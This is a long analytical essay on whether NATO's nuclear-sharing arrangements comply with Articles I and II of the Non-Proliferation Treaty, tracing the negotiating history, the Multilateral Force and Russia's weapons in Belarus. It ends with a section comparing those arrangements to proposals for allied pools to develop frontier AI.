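Foster described a narrower wartime exception to the Japanese ambassador, Takeuchi, on 13 February 1967. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, he said that "all bets would be off" once a nuclear power attacked, or backed an attacker, and nuclear use was about to follow. The treaty would then be suspended for the states defending themselves. A conventional war with no prospect of nuclear use would have left it in force. The written answer of April is broader, because the treaty would no longer apply after any decision to go to war.

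In *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*, Selezneva attributes the wartime interpretation to General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in 1969. But the United States had already given it to the Soviet Union in writing in 1967.

Hood rejects the exception. The body of the treaty does not mention war, and the preamble mentions nuclear war only as a danger to avert. Her strongest evidence is Article X, which lets a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council, and explain its reasons. A state would hardly need this procedure in a war if war ended the treaty automatically. She adds that the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and clarifies international law, concluded in 2011 that armed conflict does not in itself end or suspend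 a treaty. The Commission's articles on this are not binding.

Hood also relies on the final declaration of the 1985 review conference, in which the parties agreed on the aim of preventing proliferation "under any circumstances". This is weaker evidence, because the phrase describes an aim and NATO governments joined the consensus without giving up their plans to release warheads in wartime. She also writes that the drafters had agreed the articles would apply in war, but she reports elsewhere that the Geneva committee did not discuss wartime transfers after it received the joint text.

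Even so, Article X and the treaty's silence on war are enough to make the US position hard to defend, because it depends on an exception that the text does not contain. The United States could argue that a treaty meant to prevent nuclear war loses its purpose once such a war is about to begin. That argument would support what Foster told Takeuchi, but not the broader claim that Washington made to its allies and the Senate.

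Whether the treaty applies in war also matters in peacetime, because if it does, allied pilots are training for an act that would breach it. Article I forbids a nuclear state to "assist" a non-nuclear state in acquiring control over nuclear weapons, and an opponent of sharing could argue that the training is such assistance.

### What the Soviet silence proves

Under the doctrine of acquiescence in international law, a state can lose its right to object to another's position if it stays silent when the circumstances call for an objection. The American case for acquiescence looks good at first. The Soviet Union had the four answers in writing, heard Foster's warning, and then presented a joint treaty text with the United States in August 1967. Alberque reports that Soviet diplomats received the answers without comment and did not mention them or NATO in any later speech in the negotiations.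 Moscow had also told Washington that it would wait for the congressional hearings before ratifying, and it ratified only in March 1970, long after the answers became public.

But the Soviet Union did object in private. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's history, Roshchin told Foster later in May 1967 that the Soviet Union "will not be bound by any unilateral interpretations" and that nobody was entitled to give one. The American delegation cabled his statement home on 27 May. When Foster warned him of the consequences of an official contradiction, Roshchin explained that his government was only refusing to be bound by the interpretations, now or in the future, and was not commenting on whether they were correct.

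On 2 June Foster replied that he took this to mean only that no country could impose its interpretation on others without their agreement, and that the negotiations could therefore continue. Roshchin said Moscow would study the reply and answer if necessary. He added, as a personal view, that it might be better to agree on important interpretations in advance.

Roshchin named only the answer on European unity in his complaint, so it does not show that Moscow disputed the American position on stationing, consultation or delivery vehicles. But his refusal to be bound covered unilateral interpretations in general. He stated it privately to the government that had put them forward, and a state needs to do little more than that to avoid acquiescence. The exchange suggests that Moscow meant to tolerate the American interpretation while keeping its freedom to dispute it later.

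American officials seem to have understood this. In a letter to Clifford that Hood quotes, Katzenbach wrote that the treaty did not explicitly approve NATO's deployments because Moscow had refused to endorse them. He did not expect unilateral interpretations to bind the Soviets, and he warned that their failure to contradict the answers would not necessarily mean they agreed.

Agreement between Moscow and Washington would not settle the question for the other parties. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets out the rules of interpretation, and lawyers generally accept that these were already customary law when the NPT took effect. An interpreter starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and may turn to the drafting record if the meaning remains ambiguous. Hood explains that the drafting record counts only where it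 shows an understanding common to all the negotiating states. A paper that one co-chairman handed to the other therefore counts only if the other negotiators saw it and agreed with it.

The evidence that they did is thin. Mohamed Shaker, who wrote a three-volume history of the treaty, reports that the Americans informed "key delegations". Hood and a research assistant found no sign in the Geneva records that the full committee discussed the answers. A Swedish diplomat said in 1999 that his country had signed without knowing of them. Defenders of the American position can reply that signing did not yet commit a government to the treaty, and that governments that ratified after July 1968 could have read the Senate record first. That is true, but it is hard to see why a government should have to search another country's legislative hearings to learn what a treaty means.

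Some governments noticed the gap in the text on their own. In July 1966 Mexico's delegate observed that neither the American nor the Soviet draft seemed to forbid a nuclear power from stationing weapons abroad under its own control. In September 1967 India complained that the joint text did not address stationing or the training of non-nuclear states' forces. Mauritius made a similar complaint about storage and transport in 1968. Czechoslovakia, by contrast, declared that the articles left no loopholes.

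Hood treats these statements as evidence that the negotiators understood the text in conflicting ways, but the statements do not deserve equal weight. India wanted a stricter treaty and was pointing out a defect, whereas Czechoslovakia was using a stock phrase from Resolution 2028 to praise a text that its Soviet ally had just presented. On stationing and training, the drafting record supports NATO somewhat more than Hood acknowledges.

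The evidence on joint planning is less clear. Non-aligned governments had earlier objected strongly to it but said nothing against it when the joint text appeared. Hood infers that they thought the text prohibited joint planning. But NATO had publicly announced the Nuclear Planning Group eight months before the text appeared, so they may have decided that they could no longer prevent it.

### Objections from other members

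The parties' later conduct can also settle a treaty's meaning if they consistently act on a shared interpretation. The NPT's parties meet every five years to review it, and Hood examines the records of the ten conferences held up to 2022.

The 1975 conference is the best evidence that the parties accepted stationing. Its final document stated that all parties had "faithfully observed" Articles I and II, at a time when both superpowers openly kept nuclear weapons in allied countries. Yugoslavia let the document pass but put on record that the text did not reflect the discussion and that Yugoslavia would have voted against it. The 1985 conference only "acknowledged" the parties' own declarations that they had complied.

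Critics objected on different grounds. Sri Lanka argued in 1985 that stationing weapons in an ally's territory was itself a transfer. Peru was more concerned about the declared intention of some nuclear states to hand over control in a war. In 1995 the Philippines challenged the Netherlands to say whether it was a nuclear or a non-nuclear state, and Germany maintained that the Americans had always kept command and control of the weapons on its soil. Venezuela, a non-aligned state, did not agree with the critics, and said in 1990 that the articles did not explicitly prohibit a nuclear state from keeping weapons abroad under its own control.

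Before the 2000 conference, the New Agenda Coalition, a group of states pressing for disarmament, proposed a statement that the treaty's articles bind all parties "at all times and in all circumstances". According to Selezneva, eleven European states tried to add language against nuclear sharing to the 2010 conference's action plan. They included Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands, which are NATO members and host American bombs. The final plan referred only to reducing all nuclear weapons "regardless of their type and location". But a host may want the bombs removed for political reasons without believing that they are illegal.

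The Non-Aligned Movement, a forum set up in 1961 for states outside the two Cold War blocs, at first asked nuclear states to refrain from sharing. By 2022 it was calling the practice "a clear violation" of both articles. China also criticised it. These protests could not undo an agreement that the parties had already reached in 1975 or 1985. But Yugoslavia's reservation and the weak wording of 1985 make it doubtful that they had reached one, and if they had not, the protests show that they still have not.

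### Russia's charge and the weapons in Belarus

After 1970 the Soviet Union still held that NATO's nuclear sharing violated at least the spirit of the treaty. Selezneva explains that it said so quietly because it kept a large nuclear force on its own allies' territory. Once those weapons were back on national territory at the end of the Cold War, Russia began to demand that the United States withdraw its nuclear weapons from Europe, and it criticized nuclear sharing more openly.

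At an NPT meeting in 2014, Russia first accused NATO of breaking the treaty. Mikhail Ulyanov, the head of its delegation, repeated the charge at the review conference on 27 April 2015. He said that sharing violated Articles I and II because NATO trained servicemen from non-nuclear states to use nuclear weapons and included those states in nuclear planning. Alberque regards this as a break with a policy Moscow had followed since the mid-1960s. He links it to a decade of worsening relations, which culminated in American accusations in 2014 that Russia had violated two other agreements. Selezneva thinks the immediate cause of the charge was the American accusation that Russia had broken the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, after which Moscow saw less need to be polite.

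Ulyanov's charge concerned training and planning, but in September 1966 Soviet negotiators gave up the wording on participation and information that would have covered both. Russia must now argue that "transfer" and "control" prohibit the same activities. Roshchin's reservation leaves Russia free to argue this, but it would be difficult to show that the drafters kept a ban after deliberately removing its wording.

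Russia then adopted much the same practice. On 27 February 2022 Belarusians voted, according to the official result, for a new constitution that dropped a ban on nuclear weapons in the country. That August, at the review conference, Russia again said that NATO's exercises with non-nuclear members were contrary to Articles I and II. On 25 March 2023 President Vladimir Putin said he would place tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges than strategic ones, in Belarus. Russian personnel began training Belarusians in April. Putin said on 16 June that the first warheads had arrived, and the Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko, said in December that the deliveries were complete. These claims come from the two presidents, who both had reason to advertise the deployment.

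Putin defended the arrangement with Belarus by pointing out that the Americans had long kept weapons in allied countries and trained allied pilots to use them. He said Russia and Belarus would do the same "without violating our obligations". This contradicts Ulyanov's argument. If training allied crews breaks the treaty, Russia has been in breach of Article I since the spring of 2023 and Belarus of Article II. If it does not, the main part of the charge against NATO fails. Neither Russia nor Belarus has published a detailed legal case distinguishing the two arrangements.

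The deployment does not settle the treaty's meaning either, even though Russia and the United States now follow similar practices. Later conduct settles a treaty's meaning only if it shows that the parties as a whole agree on it, and the non-aligned states do not agree.

### Where the three accounts differ

Alberque was working for NATO when Ifri, a French research institute, published his history, though he wrote in a personal capacity. He argues that the superpowers wrote Articles I and II so that NATO's arrangements would comply with them. The words that the Soviet negotiators dropped are good evidence for this. His argument is weaker when he moves from what the two governments intended to what the treaty requires of everyone who joined it. He also presents Moscow's acceptance as more complete than it was, judging by Roshchin's statement.

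In her chapter for the PIR Center, a Russian non-proliferation research institute, Selezneva writes in one place that Moscow "allegedly" agreed to limited sharing and in another that it accepted the arrangements "de facto". She accepts that the American interpretation fits a narrow reading of the text but thinks that sharing may violate the treaty's spirit. This is a much weaker criticism than Ulyanov's. A treaty's purpose can help a lawyer choose between two meanings of an ambiguous word, but it does not create a separate obligation.

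As she summarises it, NATO replies that nuclear sharing is older than the treaty, that all the signatories accepted it, and that later arms control treaties left it unchanged. The Swedish account contradicts the claim about the signatories. The later treaties NATO cites, such as SALT and START, were agreements between Washington and Moscow, so they are weak evidence of what other governments believed.

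Hood, an associate professor of international law at the University of Auckland, had always read Articles I and II as banning nuclear sharing. To her surprise, she now thinks that the text, the drafting record and later practice are too ambiguous to show whether stationing, training and joint planning are lawful. She is sure only that the treaty applies in war. Her conclusion depends heavily on the rule that drafting records must show an understanding shared by all the negotiators. If an understanding between the two principal drafters were enough, NATO's case would be much stronger.

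Hood and Alberque disagree less about the history than about its legal effect. Hood cites research by Daniel Khalessi, who argues that the Johnson administration deliberately made the wording ambiguous to preserve NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangements. Alberque could accept most of that. But an ambiguous ban helps the governments that already share weapons, because critics cannot prove a breach without establishing what the treaty prohibits.

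For this reason Hood recommends that opponents turn to Article VI, which commits every party to negotiate in good faith on effective measures towards nuclear disarmament. In a 1996 advisory opinion the International Court of Justice held that this obligation includes a duty to bring the negotiations to a conclusion. Hood accepts that Article VI did not prohibit sharing in 1968, but she argues that if the NATO states had made steady progress towards disarmament since then, they would long ago have started to dismantle their sharing arrangements.

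The argument's weak point is that Article VI sets no timetable and does not mention sharing, so a government could claim to be meeting the obligation by other means. Hood acknowledges this but replies that sharing must eventually end if states keep moving towards disarmament. Her argument is stronger against new arrangements, such as the one in Belarus or those that Japan and South Korea have shown interest in, because a state that begins to share nuclear weapons is moving away from disarmament.

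## Did Soviet opposition end the plans for a joint NATO force?

Article I rules out a NATO force that owns nuclear warheads, but Washington had stopped promoting the Multilateral Force (MLF) two years before it agreed to that wording. Soviet diplomats had protested against the MLF since April 1963, but the Americans kept pursuing it for more than a year and a half. The plan then stalled in the winter of 1964–65, mainly because of disagreements among the allies and doubts in Washington. Soviet opposition had more effect in 1966, when the Americans had to decide whether to keep the right to revive the plan.

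### British reluctance and the Atlantic Nuclear Force

Britain had never liked the MLF. According to Baylis's *The UK and the Origins of Non-Proliferation Treaty*, the government thought it far too expensive, and the Admiralty considered mixed crews militarily unsound. Macmillan's ministers did not want to refuse Washington outright, so in 1963 the defence minister, Peter Thorneycroft, suggested a cheaper force of existing tactical aircraft and missiles. It would have mixed nationalities by squadron, not within each aircraft, and left out Britain's future Polaris submarines. American officials saw the proposal as an attempt to undermine the MLF and rejected it.

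Labour won the election of October 1964 after its leader, Harold Wilson, had promised to renegotiate the Nassau agreement. In office he kept the British deterrent and proposed an Atlantic Nuclear Force (ANF) in place of the MLF. Britain would contribute its bombers and Polaris submarines, the United States would add forces of its own, and France could join. Allies without nuclear weapons would take part in a jointly owned element with mixed crews, and Britain and the United States would keep a veto over the use of the force. West Germany, which would have been a leading shareholder in the MLF, would have owned part of one component of the ANF, alongside much larger British and American forces.

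Many commentators have concluded that Wilson proposed the ANF only to kill the MLF. Baylis thinks his motives were more complicated. Washington and Bonn both supported nuclear sharing, so Wilson did not want to reject it outright, and the proposal also drew attention away from his promise about Nassau and helped to hold his party together. Baylis finds little enthusiasm for the ANF within Wilson's government. Washington now had two schemes to reconcile, and its allies agreed on neither.

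### Doubts elsewhere in the alliance

Other governments were not much keener. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) says that almost all European states opposed the MLF because it might give West Germany too large a nuclear role. This probably overstates the opposition, since several allies lent sailors to the trial aboard the *Claude V. Ricketts*, though that cost much less than buying a share of 25 ships. According to Schrafstetter's *Die dritte Atommacht* (1999), a German history of British non-proliferation policy, military leaders in every NATO country thought the force militarily useless.

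Even West Germany's interest was uncertain. Brands (2007) reports in *Non-Proliferation and the Dynamics of the Middle Cold War* that two British ministers argued over whether Bonn wanted the force or only hoped to please Washington, and that Bonn turned out not to be firmly committed to it. If Bonn only wanted to please Washington, the Americans and the West Germans were each backing the plan largely for the other's sake.

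The plan's American supporters also had different aims. Brands describes a group of officials nicknamed the "theologians", led by George Ball and Walt Rostow, who saw nuclear sharing as a way to strengthen the Atlantic community. Kennedy and Bundy regarded the MLF as the least unattractive way to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons of its own, so they had no reason to keep it if they found a better one. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, a study of nuclear cooperation between rival powers, cites the historian Roland Popp's view that Kennedy had privately decided before his death that he would rather be rid of the MLF.

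Congress limited what any American president could offer, since a force that gave Bonn a real share of the warheads would have needed a new law. Johnson later said he had supported the MLF because he thought both Kennedy and Congress were for it. McDonnell thinks he was wrong about both.

### Johnson's order of December 1964

Johnson began to withdraw his support for the joint force after he won the presidential election in November 1964. McDonnell suggests he did so because he no longer felt bound by what he took to be Kennedy's policy, he had grown more confident in foreign affairs, and a campaign advertisement about the danger of nuclear war had shown how popular a non-proliferation treaty might be.

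On 9 December he saw Wilson and Gromyko. According to the State Department's record, he told Wilson he would try to find areas of agreement on the British paper "without commitment". He stressed to Gromyko his concern that other countries would follow China in building a bomb.

Eight days later, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 322* (1964), Johnson told Rusk and McNamara that no American official was to press for a binding agreement. He saw no American need for even an agreement in principle within the next three months. Any deal with Britain had to take account of West Germany's interests, and any deal with West Germany had to take account of other European states. The United States would not sign any agreement that closed the door to France, or any agreement at all before it had carefully explored French opinion. Since France was building its own deterrent and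 wanted no part in an American-led force, it's hard to see what agreement could have met all these conditions.

Johnson did not cancel the plan, however. He listed three advantages of an agreement: Britain would give up its separate strategic deterrent, the danger of a "separate nuclear adventure by the Germans" would fall sharply, and the allies would move towards collective defence. He also insisted that the United States keep its veto over firing, and that members could revise the force's charter only by unanimous approval. The unanimity rule partly addressed Dobrynin's prediction that the force would move to majority voting. Johnson accepted only one reason to reconsider the charter, the political unification of Europe.

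The order was secret, but the new attitude became public within days. On 22 December American officials told reporters that they were not setting a deadline, and NZPA-Reuter's *N.A.T.O. May Change Nuclear Policy* described early agreement on the MLF as "put in the background".

Soviet warnings may have added to Johnson's caution, but he would have faced the British, French and West German difficulties without them. On 5 December, less than two weeks before Johnson signed the order, Gromyko warned Rusk that Moscow would regard the MLF as a hostile act, so the warning could have influenced him. But Johnson did not mention the Soviet Union in the order, and his conditions mostly concerned the allies. He also still presented a joint force as a way of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union argued that it would spread them.

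### What remained alive until 1966

Johnson's order ended the campaign for the force, but the policy remained. In January 1965, a committee on proliferation under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, advised him not to delay a treaty until a decision on an Atlantic force. Johnson formally endorsed its findings in June. Yet the American draft treaty of August 1965 still left room for a joint force. According to an internal paper by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, now in the National Security Archive, the United States "stood foursquare" with West Germany on keeping that option. Schrafstetter titles her account of this period "a short renaissance of the MLF".

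In November 1965, shortly before Erhard's visit, Johnson met his advisers at his Texas ranch. A White House agenda (1965) set out their views. Ball wanted the United States to lead in creating a collective force in which the West Germans would buy a share, and to press Britain to give up its independent deterrent. Bundy thought the West Germans misled themselves about the value of such a force, and wanted to tell them candidly that Europe had no consensus on it. He preferred more consultation on targets, planning and weapons design, without ruling out a shared weapons system later. McNamara would support a force if Johnson was ready to press for it intensely and continuously, but otherwise wanted a decision to stop expecting one. Rusk feared that the West Germans would feel betrayed, and was willing to let the discussion run through the winter.

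Two weeks later, McDonnell reports, Bundy told Johnson that the Germans "no longer really expect that we will support an MLF". Even so, when Erhard visited Washington in December, the United States assured him that it still considered the MLF compatible with a treaty. Dropping the plan would have lost Washington goodwill in Bonn, and formally keeping it did no harm so long as nobody was close to a deal with Moscow.

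The plan's supporters in the State Department gave way gradually. In February 1966 the department's policy planners still assumed that collective sharing arrangements would be necessary to contain West German ambitions. The National Security Archive calls this perhaps "one of the last gasps" of the hardware advocates. By April, Rostow told Johnson that he, Ball, Rusk and McNamara all agreed on the need to concentrate on nuclear consultation, according to the editors' note to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 345*. The National Security Archive dates the change earlier, describing the MLF as "becoming a non-issue" by August 1965. That may be true of the planned ships, but Moscow was still refusing to sign a treaty that allowed them.

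Bonn was losing interest too. In September 1966 Thomas Hughes, head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, reported that West Germany had pressed for a hardware solution with "decreasing urgency" since the spring of 1965. He attributed this to the suspension of talks on the MLF and the ANF, to the new committee of defence ministers where West Germans could raise their concerns, and to the crisis France had caused in NATO. If Hughes was right, Bonn was losing interest partly because of Johnson's order.

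West German leaders nonetheless had a reason to hold on to the claim. According to Brands, Erhard implied that he would want Soviet bloc concessions on German reunification before he gave up the MLF. In *Lawrence Weiler* (Kimball and Atlas, 2017), Weiler, who helped negotiate the treaty for the United States, also said that the Germans wanted to use the force to bargain over reunification. Moscow objected to the MLF so strongly that the force had some bargaining value even if nobody ever built it, so Soviet opposition may have prolonged Bonn's claim. Washington did not support the tactic, and Brands thinks it was unrealistic because the Soviet bloc feared a united Germany.

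### How the option closed

In May 1966 Foster suggested to Rusk a treaty formula that "neither expressly permits nor prohibits" a hardware option. Early in June Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, gave him a reason to go further. According to McDonnell, Dobrynin indicated that Moscow was concerned about the hardware solution, but not about American weapons in West Germany or closer consultation among the allies. He did not promise that Moscow would sign if Washington gave up the hardware, but the Americans now had a good idea of what Moscow would require for a treaty.

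Foster went to Bonn at the beginning of July. He told the foreign minister, Gerhard Schröder, and the defence minister, Kai-Uwe von Hassel, that American policy had not changed, but that he personally saw no sense in holding out for a hardware solution that was "ever more unobtainable". He added that Congress was unlikely to change the law on transferring warheads. Von Hassel hinted that West Germany might give up its claim to a hardware solution. Three days later Erhard wrote to Johnson that he supported a treaty but it must keep the MLF option open.

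The British wanted to settle the matter. A Foreign Office brief for Wilson's visit to Washington that month, quoted by Baylis, proposed asking Johnson whether he would help persuade the Germans to give up hardware solutions. If NATO set up a body for nuclear consultation instead, Britain could "forget the ANF proposal in its original form". On 2 September Rostow, once one of the MLF's leading supporters, suggested to Johnson that the United States promise Moscow a permanent American veto over firing. He thought Washington could persuade the Europeans to accept it.

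When Erhard reached Washington in late September, money was a more pressing problem than nuclear sharing. West Germany had agreed to offset the dollars the United States spent on keeping troops there, largely by buying American arms, and it had fallen behind. The State Department's *Telephone Conversation Between President Johnson and Secretary of Defense McNamara* records their discussion of the dispute on the evening of 26 September. McNamara expected the troops to cost about $850 million a year in foreign exchange, of which the West Germans were offering to offset only $350 million. He thought the United States could withdraw some 55,000 troops and half its air force units and return them within two weeks in a crisis. Johnson wanted Erhard to admit that he could not afford to have the troops there.

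Neither man mentioned nuclear sharing, so the call is not evidence that Johnson traded troops for the MLF, but it does show how little leverage Erhard had. McDonnell cites the historian Thomas Schwartz, who suggests that Erhard may have been readier to abandon the force because he was weak at home and a successful visit mattered to him. Martin Hillenbrand, an American diplomat who had dealt with the payments, recalled in an interview (*Martin Hillenbrand*, Digital Library of Georgia, 1985) that Johnson "leaned very heavily" on Erhard, who went home in "a state of semi-shock". But Hillenbrand had not been present and was speaking about two decades later.

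Erhard and Schröder were mild on the nuclear question. The State Department's cable on the talks, quoted by McDonnell, reported that they were "not pressing for hardware solutions at present" and wanted a voice in the deterrent. That did not amount to renouncing hardware solutions. Rusk was not wholly open with Erhard. He had told Gromyko two days earlier that the two sides agreed on 99 per cent of the problem, but according to the arms control agency's list of contacts with Bonn, he told Erhard that the same meeting had brought no progress.

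On 18 October Rusk decided to give the Soviets the new treaty language, which excluded the hardware option, before showing it to the allies. He reasoned that it would be pointless to stir up the allies until he knew Moscow was serious, and that the text would bind nobody until Washington had consulted them. Two days later Katzenbach assured the West German ambassador there was nothing new since Johnson's meeting with Gromyko, and that there would be no agreement without consultation. When Kiesinger complained early in 1967 that Washington had kept his country in the dark, the agency's own paper traced the complaint to Rusk's decision. In it, G. W. Moser wrote that the Americans were "victimized by our previous record" of supporting German interests.

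### The Nuclear Planning Group

On 14 December 1966 allied ministers agreed to set up two permanent bodies, according to the communiqué printed in Hansard (1966). The Nuclear Defence Affairs Committee, open to every NATO country, would deal with policy, and the smaller Nuclear Planning Group (NPG) would do the detailed work under it. The United States, Britain, Italy and West Germany had permanent seats on the NPG, and other members of the integrated military structure took turns in the remaining three.

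McNamara proposed consultation in 1965 partly because allied ministers knew little about nuclear weapons, since they depended on the Americans for both the weapons and the expertise. He hoped that once they understood what a nuclear war would do, they would spend more on conventional forces and, in McDonnell's quotation, "end talk of a multilateral force". By September 1966 Hughes's bureau had concluded that a permanent place in a consultative body would probably satisfy West Germany's wish for status.

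In April 1967 the group's ministers noted that it allowed governments "to exert a direct influence on nuclear planning" (NATO 1967). Helga Haftendorn, a German historian quoted by Baylis, writes that Bonn no longer wanted a finger on the trigger and now wanted a hand on the safety catch. This slightly overstates the power the NPG gave its members. A member could question American plans and argue against a target, but the dual key was still its only real means of preventing a weapon's use.

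### Which cause did most?

Historians differ partly because some are explaining why Washington stopped promoting the fleet and others why it gave up the option of one. McDonnell reports that Popp emphasizes the White House's role, arguing that Kennedy already wanted to be rid of the MLF and that Johnson came to the same view after his election. David Gill, a historian of British nuclear policy, gives more weight to the alliance's own solution, the NPG. He writes that it removed nuclear sharing from politics "in a relatively painless way", though this may reflect the British experience. Lahti calls the outcome a "silent abandonment".

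Brands argues that Washington and Moscow were contending with their allies as well as with each other, and that their cooperation strained both alliances. He attributes the American concessions of 1966 to Johnson, who wanted a compromise on the treaty after developments in India. The change was therefore in Washington's desire for a treaty. McDonnell agrees that the superpowers decided the matter between them and gave their allies "a respectful hearing but not a veto". Drawing on Francis Gavin, he notes that American efforts to inhibit the spread of nuclear weapons included denying them to allies. Schrafstetter also sees the superpowers' policy as aimed partly at nuclear and would-be nuclear powers in their own camps.

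Marc Trachtenberg treats the German nuclear question as central to the Cold War in Europe. According to Brands, he speculates that Khrushchev started the Berlin crises of 1958–61 because he feared German access to nuclear weapons. If so, Soviet opposition was older than the MLF and did not depend on the details of any particular plan. Weiler's recollection supports this view from the American side. He believed that Moscow would not discuss limits on strategic weapons until it could stop worrying about Germany's nuclear future, and he noted that Washington announced agreement to hold such talks on the day it signed the treaty. He also thought that Johnson's decision to kill the MLF was critical, and that the State Department's European section had resisted the treaty for fear of antagonising the allies. Weiler worked for the arms control agency, which had fought that section, so his account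 may favour his own side.

The chronology fits Popp's explanation of why the fleet was abandoned and Brands's explanation of why the option was. Moscow's opposition cannot by itself explain Johnson's change of course in December 1964, because Moscow had objected loudly for more than a year without stopping Kennedy or Johnson. The allies' disagreements and Johnson's own doubts are enough to explain it. The Soviet role was greater in 1966, even though American motives had changed more than Soviet ones. Washington wanted a treaty badly enough to make concessions, and Moscow determined which concessions were needed. If the Soviet Union had not cared about the MLF, the United States could have signed something close to its own draft in 1965 and kept Bonn's option open indefinitely.

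### Would the plan have come back?

Bonn had not given up the idea for good. According to McDonnell, the West Germans still wanted a hardware solution in July 1966, "if not in the form of the MLF then in some form". Three days after NATO created the NPG, the American ambassador, George McGhee, discussed the MLF and a European nuclear force with Franz Josef Strauss, who had returned to the cabinet. Without a treaty, a future West German government could have raised the idea again whenever it lost confidence in American protection.

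But a revival would have faced the same obstacles as before, and some had grown. Britain had lost interest even in its own proposal, Rostow and Ball had accepted consultation, and Congress showed no sign of changing the law. Money was also short. By *Time*'s 1963 figures, West Germany's share of the fleet would have cost about $200 million a year, more than half of what it offered in 1966 to offset the cost of American troops. Some of that money could have counted towards the offset if Bonn had spent it on American missiles, so cost alone might not have ruled the fleet out. Still, a fleet like the one Merchant promoted in 1963 would probably not have returned. A European force built around British or French weapons seems more likely, though Britain or France would have had to share weapons that both had so far kept for themselves.

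Moscow's main gain from the treaty was a lower risk that the MLF or ANF would be revived. McDonnell lists this among the reasons the bargain suited the Soviets, and adds that they could trust it because a joint force would need a large and expensive organisation that nobody could hide. Any party could still withdraw from the treaty, and on the American interpretation allies could own ships and missiles. But a future president who wanted to give NATO its own warheads would have to break or leave a treaty with most of the world, whereas in 1964 he would only have had to persuade Congress and the allies.

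### What Bonn received

West Germany gave up its claim to share in owning nuclear warheads and got a permanent seat in the NPG. It also kept its part in the dual-key arrangements, along with the American assurances about what the treaty allowed, but it got nothing on reunification.

The joint force was no longer Bonn's main worry by 20 December 1966, when McGhee handed Willy Brandt, the new foreign minister, the text of Article I. When Brandt visited Washington in February 1967, he also raised industrial espionage and nuclear blackmail, and West German officials spent much of that winter on inspections and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Bonn and its partners in Euratom, the European atomic energy community, wanted to keep their own inspectors rather than have the International Atomic Energy Agency replace them. Washington and Moscow eventually agreed that the agency would have overall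 authority while Euratom carried out inspections in Europe.

West Germany still hesitated. Johnson joked that the Germans "had practically written the Treaty", but their government did not sign when the treaty opened for signature in July 1968. It signed in November 1969, after Brandt had become chancellor, and ratified the treaty only in May 1975.

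## What would partners in an allied AI pool receive, and what would a transfer ban catch?

Governments that pooled money and computing power to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, would have to decide what each partner got, as NATO's members did with nuclear weapons. A developer trains such a model by running a very large calculation on thousands of specialised chips, which produces a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run, modify and copy the model. Most customers have only hosted access. They send requests to the owner's servers and get answers back, and the owner can cut them off.

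The main argument for a pool is that training costs the same however many people later use the model. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projects that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the largest computing cluster will cost more than $20 billion. These figures are extrapolated from past trends, and the paper advises treating them with caution. Even so, few middle-sized countries could keep up that spending alone.

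### A partnership that Washington runs

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the US government, the leading Western AI companies and allies including Britain, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. His closest model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies paid different amounts and received different levels of technology and different places in the queue.

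He considers letting the members decide by consensus, by one vote per state, or by votes in proportion to the money each pays. Each system would risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted, so he expects the US government to consult the allies but make the decisions itself. The allies could still withdraw, and some control things the project needs, such as Dutch chip-making machines and Taiwanese chip factories.

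The computing clusters would be in the United States, under American security. Belfield describes two ways for allies to use the finished model. They could get hosted access, or the project could send the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country, which would adapt the model and offer it to local users. Inspectors would check that the licensees did not copy the weights or train dangerous abilities into them. He compares this to an enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations. The comparison understates the risk of sending out the weights, because low-enriched uranium must be enriched further before it can be used in a bomb, whereas the weights are already the finished model.

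Belfield pairs the partnership with a "Secure Chips Agreement", which he calls an NPT for AI. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country whose AI regulation had not passed international inspection. He takes this from Article III of the NPT, which makes exports of nuclear material depend on safeguards. The chip agreement has no close equivalent to Articles I and II, which deal with finished weapons. It would govern who could buy the chips needed to train a model, but not whether an ally could hold the weights of an American one.

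### A project with votes and shares

*An international project to develop AGI*, a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a more specific arrangement. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Nine founding members would own the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later as non-founding members.

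Votes would be proportional to shares. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent together. Later members and companies could buy 23 per cent, and the project would reserve the last 10 per cent for countries in good standing. The United States could pass ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes. The nine founders together would hold 67 per cent, just enough to pass them. The plan's summary also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree, but the attached draft treaty omits this requirement.

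That omission matters because companies could buy shares but not vote. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent of the voting shares. Under the draft treaty, that would be enough to take major decisions alone.

Members would need the project's approval to train any model using more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. Half the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, with switches that the leaders of every founding member could use to shut it down. The project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders. The author doubts that Washington would accept the shutdown switches and has become more hesitant about the whole idea since first writing about it.

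### A pool without the United States or China

In a memo, Abecassis and 28 colleagues, including the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, propose a partnership of "bridge powers", countries that have substantial talent, data and computing power but cannot stay at the frontier alone. The group estimates that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent.

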